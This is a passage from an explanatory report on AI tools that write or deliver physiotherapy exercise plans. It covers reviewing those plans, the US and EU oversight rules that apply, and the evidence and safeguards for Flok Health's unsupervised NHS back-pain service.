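| Therapists who thought it no riskier than a paper worksheet | 18 of 20 |
| Therapists willing to adopt it | 15 of 20 |

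The only delivery error was a needless repetition. As Kim and colleagues point out, delivery was bound to be easier than monitoring because the model only had to copy. Monitoring depended on the model writing sensible checks and on the cameras reading the movement correctly, and most of the mistakes came from the cameras.

In a careful test of the software's monitoring, therapists decided beforehand which steps the patient should leave incomplete. These made up about 36% of the total, so a program that marked every step as complete would have scored badly. The software recognised 88.6% of completed steps and 87.5% of incomplete ones. The same rates would be less useful at home if patients missed fewer steps. If a patient left only 20 of 400 steps incomplete, the software would correctly report about 18 of them but would also report about 43 completed steps as incomplete, so most of the missed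 steps in the therapist's log would be errors.

Monitoring errors also affect the patient directly, because the software doesn't move on until it detects that a step is finished. If it doesn't detect that the patient has lifted an object, the patient may keep holding it until the arm tires. Two therapists doubted the system's safety, mainly because of pacing.

Kim and colleagues also estimated that a conventional exercise library could have delivered 22 of the 40 programmes. The other 18 needed something the library's settings did not cover, such as stacking cubes instead of reaching, a rubber band from home, or a rule for what to do if an object is too heavy. The researchers built the comparison library themselves from standard worksheets, so a good commercial product might do better. No real patients took part, and each therapist's session lasted an hour.

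### Writing a plan or approving one

Having the therapist write the plan changes which errors are likely. A physiotherapist who writes the invented patient's plan from her assessment will not arrive at 125 beats a minute, because nobody has suggested it. Writing plans also keeps up the skills needed to spot a wrong dose when reviewing one, and makes the reasons for the plan easy to explain to the patient or a tribunal.

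But software that translates a prescription faithfully also reproduces the therapist's mistakes. If the physiotherapist forgets to tell the patient to stop when her legs swell, the software will leave that instruction out too, whereas an AI drafting the advice itself might have included it. Kim and colleagues measured whether the programmes matched the prescriptions but did not assess the prescriptions themselves.

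Approving a draft probably suits clinicians who know the condition well enough to see at once what is wrong with it. It is riskier for the people who most want a draft, such as a new graduate with a first heart failure patient. In the comparison by Sortino and colleagues, the novice who used GPT-5 outscored the model alone but did not outscore the expert.

Neither study compared therapists who write the advice themselves with therapists who approve advice written by AI, though clinics would want that comparison. Until someone does it, clinicians could reasonably write the parts that depend on the patient (the limits, starting dose, goals and rules for when to stop) and leave the exercise descriptions, weekly layout and plain-language version to the AI. The AI can then look for anything the clinician forgot.

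Dividing the work this way saves less time than having AI draft the whole prescription. But therapists in Kim and colleagues' study still praised the time saved, because the software was built from a prescription they would have written anyway.

### Checking with yes/no questions

Reviewing is difficult partly because of the questions reviewers ask. In the study by Choi and colleagues, experts rated broad qualities such as "safety" from 1 to 5 and hardly agreed with one another (an ICC of 0.139). On a scale like this, one expert's 3 for safety could easily be another's 4.

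Lai and colleagues (2026) replaced such scales with yes/no questions based on ACSM guidelines, using AI to help select the ones that apply to each plan. According to Kihyuk Lee, agreement between raters reached 0.83 and evaluation took 63% less time than with a conventional rating scale. This was a pilot study, and the 0.83 and the 0.139 come from different plans and raters, so the gap between them overstates the effect of the questions alone.

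Google researchers developed the general method for evaluating health answers, described in *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025). They broke each broad rating into many narrow questions. This made raters more consistent but took them too long, so the researchers had a model remove the questions that did not apply. Evaluation then took about half as long as with rating scales, and raters still agreed more.

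The yes/no questions were also better than the rating scales at detecting missing patient data. The researchers generated answers to health questions for 141 people with conditions such as diabetes and severe obesity, both with their full data and with key measurements left out. In automatic scoring, the answers generated without those measurements consistently got lower marks on the yes/no questions, but often not on the rating scales. The invented patient's plan had a similar problem, since it looked fine but lacked her test result.

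The filter is a weak point because it correctly identified whether a question applied only 77% of the time. Metwally and McDuff found that this hardly affected overall scores, but an average can stay almost the same even when a question that matters to a particular patient is lost. If the filter drops "Is there a stop rule?", the reviewer may never think of it. Safety questions should stay on the list even when the filter marks them as not applicable.

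Raters can also agree perfectly on a useless question. Almost every plan in Kihyuk Lee's three-model study would pass "Does the plan mention precautions?", including the ones that gave no usable intensity for strength exercise. Questions need the patient's own limits in them:

- Is every heart-rate target at or below 96?
- Does the plan tell her to stop and get help if her legs swell?
- Does her knee have to settle by the next day before the dose rises?
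- Does she practise walking?
- Does she practise getting up from the floor?

A reviewer could see in a minute or two that the original AI plan fails all five. Writing the questions takes longer, but the physiotherapist can reuse them whenever the plan changes.

### The US test for independent review

US law gives developers a reason to build reviewable software. Software that meets four criteria, which Congress added to the law in 2016, is not a medical device, so its developer avoids the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency explains how it reads the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces in full. In short:

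1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Physical therapists count as health professionals. Software that advises patients directly can't use this exemption.

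For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends stating who the software is for, which inputs it needs, how the developer built and tested it, and on what data. The output should also give the relevant facts about the patient, including anything missing or unexpected. Developers may meet the criterion in other ways. Two of the FDA's examples fail it. One, trained on 100,000 cases, suggests follow-up after a mammogram but doesn't show the doctor which facts it took from the record or which mattered most. The other ranks treatments for depression without giving the full studies behind the ranking or showing which best match the patient.

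The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The 2022 version expected software to offer a list of options. The FDA still holds that a single specific output fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes this as allowing single recommendations to count as non-device software. That description slightly overstates the change, because the FDA has said only that it does not intend to enforce the rules in these cases, and it could reverse that policy without a change in the law.

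One of the FDA's examples, which is close to physiotherapy, is software that assigns someone with chronic low back pain to a single pathway, such as conservative care or referral to a spine surgeon, for a professional to review. The FDA will enforce the rules if the pain follows an injury and may need immediate treatment.

The FDA has mostly just moved its rule on time-critical use. In 2022 it excluded software for urgent decisions under the third criterion. It now does so under the fourth, because a professional in a hurry has no time to check the basis of the advice and is more prone to automation bias. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that such software is still a device and that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". Cooley takes the examples to mean a response needed within about 24 hours, and objects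 that the FDA's only source on automation bias is an aeronautics paper from 2004. However, the recent trials with doctors support the FDA's concern. An alarm telling a therapist to stop a session is probably time-critical, but a six-week walking plan clearly is not.

### One exercise tool, two versions

Suppose a tool proposes starting exercise plans for people with stable heart failure. The physiotherapist types in the patient's diagnoses, medicines, resting heart rate, and peak heart rate from a test report. The developer is considering two versions.

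| FDA criterion | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met: typed results only | Met: typed results only |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Met |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Doubtful: one plan, headed "Prescribe this" | Met: three plans in order of preference, all editable |
| 4. Basis open to review | Not met: "Based on the latest evidence" | Probably met: facts used and missing, dated guideline, how her results match it, and whom the developer tested it on |
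| Likely status | Medical device | Not a medical device |

Version A fails even if both versions would give the invented patient exactly the same heart-rate range. Its developer might hope that the FDA's new leniency on single recommendations would help, but that applies only if the other criteria are met. It also requires that only one option be clinically appropriate, a phrase that, as Covington points out, the FDA has not defined. In exercise it will seldom be true, since upper limits of 90 and 96 are both defensible for this patient. (A developer could reply that the FDA extends the same leniency to software that drafts a single treatment plan for cognitive impairment, provided a professional revises and finalises it.)

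Version B has a stronger case if fixed rules calculate the dose and a language model only puts it into words. If the model chooses the dose, the developer has to describe the data and testing behind that choice, which is difficult if they bought access to a general model and do not know what it was trained on. The guidance mentions AI only as one method a developer might describe, and Covington notes that it does not address chatbots for clinicians.

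Version B can also lose its status if the developer adds new features. If it analyses a phone video of the patient rising from a chair, it probably fails the first criterion, because the FDA counts ordinary pictures as medical images once software processes them for a medical purpose. It would also fail if it analysed a continuous heart-rate trace. It can use a single resting heart rate and, judging by an FDA example for people with lung disease, an average daily step count.

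Version B's status means that the developer did not need the FDA's permission to sell the tool, so a clinic should not take it as a mark of quality. The physiotherapist may be the first person outside the company to check the tool's advice. Version A, as a device, might have had to give the FDA evidence first, depending on its risk class. The test also requires only that the software make review possible. Version B still passes if a physiotherapist accepts the first of its three plans in four seconds without reviewing it.

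### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

In the US, designing software so that its advice can be reviewed can take it out of device regulation. In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively, in proportion to the risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely.

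A medical device that uses AI is generally high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs such an assessment, so a tool that writes exercise prescriptions for heart patients would probably be high-risk, while an app that suggests workouts to healthy people usually would not.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Under an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, the high-risk rules will apply to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education earlier, from 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the same dates for organisations that use these systems as for those that supply them.

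Once the rules apply, organisations using high-risk systems will have to make sure that the people overseeing those systems are competent to do so. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amendment kept this duty. A clinic that gave Version B to a receptionist would not meet it, even though the screen is good.

A European clinic buying exercise software before August 2028 can ask for the same abilities in the contract. It could require the supplier to show which patient facts the tool used, let the physiotherapist change any part of the plan, and keep a log the clinic can inspect. It could also ask for a trial period and plant a few wrong heart-rate limits to see whether its staff catch them.

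## Services where AI advises patients without a clinician checking each plan

Planted errors can test a clinic whose staff read each plan, but in some services software advises patients on exercise directly. A clinician sees only the cases that the software or the patient passes on. Responsibility then rests mostly on decisions made before any patient arrives, such as who may use the software and which answers must send a patient to a human. The clearest example is Flok Health, a Cambridge company that treats low back pain for the NHS.

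### How Flok Health screens, treats and discharges

Flok patients watch recorded videos of a real physiotherapist, and their answers to multiple-choice questions determine which video comes next. Flok's developers wrote the clinical rules in their own programming language, so the app can't generate a new exercise as a language model can. It also can't see the patient. In *There's an AI physio seeing patients in the UK*, Nover (2025) compared the app with the human therapists he was seeing in the United States, who often corrected his posture. His back felt better after the app's sessions, but he decided he was too clumsy to exercise without someone watching.

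Patients can refer themselves to Flok Health's service or be referred by a clinician, and a first video assessment determines whether the service can treat them. Flok Health's *Patient Information* (2025) limits the service to non-specific low back pain (pain with no identified serious cause), with or without sciatica in one leg. Sciatica in both legs can be a sign of cauda equina syndrome, in which compression of the nerves at the base of the spine can permanently damage bladder and bowel control.

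Most patients in the early pilots had six weekly video appointments. The software prescribed exercises and ways to manage pain, then adjusted them based on the patient's answers.

**Discharge.** The software can end the course itself. Pilot patients could keep using the app for several months afterwards.

**Escalation** means passing a case to someone qualified to decide it. The software can send a patient to a GP or the NHS 111 advice line, or arrange a remote appointment with one of Flok's doctors or physiotherapists. Patients can also leave a voice note for a physiotherapist.

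NHS Lothian reports on 2023 pilots of Flok's service with more than 1,000 NHS staff. Of those who referred themselves in Lothian, the software accepted 92% and sent 5% to another service. Flok's clinicians assessed the other 3% and accepted all but one person, who needed urgent care elsewhere.

Flok followed up the patients it had directed elsewhere, partly to validate the triage, and as far as it knows the software missed no warning signs. But those are the wrong patients for finding missed cases. Someone whose warning sign the software missed would be among the 92% it accepted, and NHS Lothian describes no similar follow-up of them. Even if Flok had traced 1,000 accepted patients and found no missed case, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000. (When nothing happens in *n* people, the upper 95% limit on the rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.)

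### What the NHS pilot measured

Cambridgeshire Community Services NHS Trust ran a 12-week pilot from February 2025. The best-known results come from the company.

| Figure | Whose figure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Back-pain waiting list 55% shorter | Flok | No comparison area |
| 856 clinician hours saved a month | Flok | Depends on the care patients would otherwise have had |
| Waits for all joint and muscle conditions 44% shorter | The trust | Other measures ran at the same time |
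| Average gain of 6.16 points on a symptom questionnaire | Flok | No comparison group |

The Guardian's *First NHS AI-run physio clinic in England halves back-pain waiting list* (2025) separates the 55% fall in the back-pain waiting list from the 44% fall in waiting times, which later coverage often did not do. The 44% fall, from about 18 weeks to about 10, reflects Flok together with community assessment days and other initiatives. McMillan (2025), in *AI-powered physiotherapy clinic given thumbs-up by MSK patients*, adds that the trust also ran "superclinics", and that Flok was said to be the only measure aimed specifically at back pain. Some of the 55% fall could still be due to the superclinics, because clinics for all joint and muscle conditions can treat back pain too. A programme of such clinics, staffed by people, shortened 18-week waiting lists by a fifth in 17 areas over the winter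 of 2024–25, according to the government press release *MSK patients to get faster care and help returning to work*.

The figure of 856 hours is at least plausible. Over 12 weeks, it comes to just under an hour for each of 2,500 patients, which is about how long an assessment and a short follow-up might take.

A shorter waiting list does not show that patients recovered, because those who give up also leave the list. The reports variously describe the 2,500 as people treated, as referrals and as people able to use the service, so it is unclear how many finished the course. McMillan reports that under 2% asked for or needed face-to-face care, but that figure might not include patients who stopped opening the app. Nover describes a trial of another back-pain app, selfBACK, in which nearly a third of participants never used it and another third used it only a few times.

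The best outcome figure is in the last row of the table. Digital Health's *AI physiotherapy clinic expands across 11 NHS regions* (2026) reports it from Flok's data. It is an average gain on the Musculoskeletal Health Questionnaire, where a change above 5 points counts as meaningful. Part of the gain would probably have happened anyway, because patients tend to seek help when their pain is at its worst and a new episode of back pain often eases without treatment. Some patients may also have got worse even though the average improved.

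In Cambridgeshire, 80% of patients rated the service as equivalent to or better than face-to-face physiotherapy. Satisfaction affects whether people will use it, but a patient can be satisfied with an assessment that missed something.

### What independent bodies have found

There is little independent evidence. NICE's *Digital technologies for managing non-specific low back pain* (2024) recommended Flok and four other products for use only in research, because there was little or no evidence for them. NICE wanted trusts to pay for these with company, research or non-core NHS money. It last reviewed the guidance in April 2026 and kept the research-only recommendation.

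NHS Lothian planned to evaluate safety and patient outcomes, but *NHS Lothian Trial AI Digital Back Pain Clinic* (Smith-Garrett, 2026) describes the trial without giving results. No controlled trial of Flok appears to have been published.

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and care providers in England, registered Flok in March 2023 after the assessment it gives new services. In late November 2026, CQC's public entry for the service, *Flok Health*, still listed it as not yet inspected. Patients can therefore learn little from the registration about how the service has performed since, though the lack of an inspection is not a finding against Flok.

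The service has grown anyway, and by February 2026 it covered 11 NHS areas, where 2.4 million people could use it if they had back pain. NHS England had encouraged this in October 2025 by asking trusts to consider digital services with suitable regulatory approval. That approval concerns whether the software is safe and performs as its maker intends. NICE was asking whether patients do better with it and whether it is worth the money, and a product can be approved before those questions are answered.

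Cambridgeshire Community Services NHS Trust's *Flok Health AI MSK Clinic* (2025) describes a £100,000 contract, running to March 2026, for Flok to "fully manage eligible patients" on the trust's behalf. The notice lists price as the only award criterion, although the trust may have weighed safety earlier in the process.

NICE has listed the data that would settle most of these doubts: pain and disability, quality of life, how many people still use the product after 30 days and after six months to a year, harms, and visits to GPs, physiotherapists and emergency departments. An NHS trust is well placed to collect the data on visits, since they appear in patients' NHS records even if the patients stop using the app.

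### Services where a therapist supervises many patients

Sword Health and Hinge Health keep a therapist involved and use AI to help the therapist treat more patients. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Virtual MSK Solutions Patient Guide* (2024) describes some virtual products that use a phone or computer camera to give patients feedback on how they move, typically with AI analysis.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute assessed eight virtual services in its *Virtual MSK Solutions Assessment Report* (2024) and concluded that completing physical therapy, virtually or in person, can improve health more than usual care. The institute is funded entirely by the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, so the companies did not pay for the assessment. However, according to the report, the institute did not test the products itself and the companies could submit data. Any findings based on that data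 depend on how well the companies collected it.

Involving a therapist did not guarantee a service a better recommendation from NICE. NICE lets the NHS use Hinge Health while the company gathers more evidence, but limits Sword's Digital Therapist, like Flok, to research.

*Applying AI to Safely and Effectively Scale Care* compares digital care in which therapists used an AI-powered portal with digital care in which they didn't. This comparison is well suited to testing whether the portal helps or harms a supervised service. It can't show whether a service could do without therapists, because both groups had them.

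The number of patients per therapist matters as much as the software, but companies seldom make it easy to find. NICE tells trusts to verify that a company has an appropriate physiotherapy workforce but sets no maximum caseload. Suppose a therapist has 35 hours a week for 300 patients, or seven minutes each. If the software flags 30 of them and each gets half an hour, the other 270 share the remaining 20 hours, about four and a half minutes each. With 1,000 patients and the same proportion flagged, the flagged patients alone would need 50 hours, leaving the therapist no time to supervise the other 900.

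A trust buying such a service should ask for the therapists' actual caseload and the share of patients whose records a therapist opened last week. It should also ask how the portal orders patients. If the portal sorts by reported pain, a patient who has a serious problem but plays down their pain will appear near the bottom of the list.

Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher whose company develops AI for radiology, told Nover that doctors and AI reviewing the same cases are sometimes barely more accurate than doctors alone, and that clearly dividing the work between them avoids this problem. Reviewers often miss errors, so a nominal check may add little. But dividing the work only succeeds if the software can identify the cases it should handle.

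### Rules for software that advises patients directly

In Britain and the EU, software that a company intends for treating a condition is generally a medical device, and its class depends on its risk. Makers of most Class I software self-declare that it meets the rules, but an outside body must assess Class IIa software. ABHI, a trade association for health technology companies, told the UK device regulator that enforcement among self-declared products has been "especially low-visibility".

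Flok moved from Class I to Class IIa under EU rules in autumn 2025. According to *Flok Health's AI technology breaks the mould* (McMillan, 2025), the new class lets the software make diagnostic decisions and run the whole pathway unsupervised. The staff pilots and the Cambridgeshire pilot took place before that approval. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees the software as a medical device in the UK, and the CQC oversees Flok as a care provider in England.

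Whether software is regulated as a medical device depends largely on its maker's stated purpose. An app that offers workouts to healthy people is usually not a medical device. A general chatbot may also fall outside the device rules if its maker does not present it as a treatment, even when a patient uses it to get the same back exercises that Flok prescribes.

In the United States, a developer of software for patients can't use the independent-review exemption, but might hope that the software qualifies as a "general wellness" product. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) sets out the FDA's January 2026 criteria for products with non-invasive sensors. Among other things, the product must not be intended to treat a disease or prompt specific medical action, or display unvalidated values that mimic clinical ones.

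A wristband that shows a healthy runner her heart rate could meet these criteria, but a programme that keeps the invented patient between 80 and 90 beats a minute because of her heart failure could not, since it is treating a disease. A wellness product may suggest that seeing a professional could help, but it may not give a diagnosis or run continuing alerts to manage a condition. A company that wants to stay in the wellness category therefore has a reason to leave out the instruction the patient most needs, which is to stop and call her heart team if her legs swell.

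UK law may change. In September 2026, a national commission made 44 recommendations on AI in healthcare, and the MHRA has accepted them all. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that this brings no immediate legal change. One recommendation would clarify when wellbeing tools are not medical devices.

### What replaces the check on each plan

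If no clinician checks each plan, a service needs other ways to prevent or catch a bad one. The table shows a reasonable way to divide responsibility, though a contract could change it.

| Safeguard | Who should answer for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Entry limits | The company; the trust for the patients it sends | A patient leaves out a symptom |
| Fixed exercise library | The company's clinicians | A sound exercise, done badly |
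| Escalation triggers | The company; then the service receiving the patient | The app never asks, or nobody can see the patient |
| Sampling of cases | The company's clinical lead; the trust checks | Too few cases, or only the easy ones |
| Incident reporting | The company and any clinician involved; the MHRA acts on reports | Nobody connects the harm with the app |
| Checks after updates | The manufacturer | The tests repeat the developers' assumptions |

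Entry limits depend on patients giving honest and complete answers. Flok Health's *Terms and Conditions* (2025) make the patient "solely responsible" for the accuracy of the information they enter. That is fair when a patient lies about their age, but much less fair when they don't mention numbness around the groin because they don't see how it relates to their back. The company has to ask about such numbness in words the patient understands.

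A fixed library prevents some language model errors, such as giving different doses when the same request is repeated. But it doesn't show whether the patient is doing the exercise properly.

An AI service needs clear triggers for escalating to human care and somewhere to send people. Tarre (2026) reports in *Tāmaki Health launches AI coach for primary care patients* that the New Zealand provider's coach, for people with diabetes and other long-term conditions, directs patients to human care if it detects physical symptoms or mental distress, or if they ask for more support. For suspected cauda equina syndrome, the English pathway sets a four-hour target for an emergency MRI scan, but Penningtons Manches Cooper's *The cauda equina pathway* objects that many district hospitals don't have the staff to scan around the clock. A patient whom an app correctly sends to hospital at night may therefore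 have to wait for a scan, as may a patient sent by a human physiotherapist.

A clinician who reviews a random sample of cases will find common faults but usually miss rare ones. If the software wrongly accepts one patient in 1,000, reading 100 accepted cases gives only about a 10% chance of seeing one of these errors. A better approach is to read the records of patients whose pain rose or who stopped using the app, and to check every accepted patient for later emergency visits.

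Flok also tests its software with invented patients. Edinburgh BioQuarter's *UK's first AI physio clinic trialled by NHS to tackle wait times* describes a program that creates several thousand of them every night, puts them through the clinic and checks the responses. It likens this to a large clinical audit. The tests can concentrate on dangerous combinations of answers and catch a fault on the night it appears. An audit, however, looks at what happened to real people. Invented patients give the answers their designers thought of, so they can't reveal that real patients misread a question.

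Incident reporting is weaker when no clinician is present. In the UK, problems with medical devices should go to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that many clinicians don't know the scheme covers AI devices, and patients are unlikely to know more. The app should ask patients about harm and explain how to report it.

When the company updates fixed rules, it can rerun old cases and examine every change in the output. A service built on a language model would have to run each case several times, because its answers can vary even without an update. The commission recommends pre-approved plans that define which changes a developer may make and within what limits. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* says the FDA already uses this approach.

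Flok is both the manufacturer and the care provider, so it can't blame a software supplier for a missed warning sign. The CQC lists two people as responsible for the service, a registered manager and the chief executive, Finn Stevenson. The trust is still responsible for choosing Flok and for having a route back into NHS care. The CSP wants a clear route to human review as well as accountability from the physiotherapist. Since no clinician reads each plan in an automated service, accountability has to mean that a named clinician answers for the rules and limits that produced the plan and has the authority to switch the service off.

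### Access and missed cases

The best argument for these services is that many patients would otherwise get nothing for months. Nearly 350,000 people in England were waiting for treatment of joint and muscle problems in September 2024. Patient experts told NICE that quicker support can speed improvement and may stop new pain from becoming chronic. Patients on a waiting list also get no safety screening, so someone who develops numbness in week three of an 18-week wait has to recognise the danger alone. An app that asks about numbness every week might catch it.

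The app also suits people who can't leave work for an appointment. *Thousands more people receive faster access to expert support* (McMillan, 2026) reports that Flok sees more patients from deprived backgrounds, on average, than face-to-face services in the same areas. It gives no figures, but if the claim is true, it partly answers the CSP's worry that apps will widen health inequalities. The app doesn't help people who lack a suitable phone or don't read English well, and Flok's software supports only British English.

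The CSP also disputes that the wait is unavoidable. Its chief executive, John Cowman, told The Guardian that recruitment freezes were keeping newly qualified physiotherapists out of NHS jobs. If so, the app should be compared with the staff the same money would buy. A £100,000 contract would pay for perhaps two physiotherapists for a year. They could not give 2,500 patients a full course of treatment, so the app might still treat more people, but nobody has shown which option would help more people get better.

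The hardest objection to answer is that screening misses some patients with dangerous conditions. Suppose 10,000 people with back pain use an app, and ten of them have a dangerous cause. The app detects eight on the first day and accepts the other two. The eight are probably better off than they would have been on a waiting list, but the two may be worse off, because they believe they have been assessed and may put up with new symptoms for longer. Whether the app does more good than harm for the ten depends on how many would have sought urgent help without it, and on how many of the missed patients delay seeking help because they feel looked after. There are no published figures for either.

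Given that uncertainty, it is reasonable to offer adults with uncomplicated back pain the choice of such a service. The *Low Back Pain self-referral form* from GSTT, a London hospital trust, lets patients choose between Flok and face-to-face physiotherapy. NICE's patient experts also wanted people who try an app to keep their place in the queue, which would make a poor result much less harmful.

The case for unsupervised advice is far weaker for the hypothetical patient with heart failure and a bad knee. Flok planned to launch a knee service in 2026, and she might well try to sign up for a similar one. Her safe exercise range depends on an exercise test and her beta-blocker dose, and a knee questionnaire might not cover either. An unsupervised service should identify her heart failure through its entry questions, decline to give her a plan, and refer her to a clinician who can interpret the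 test.
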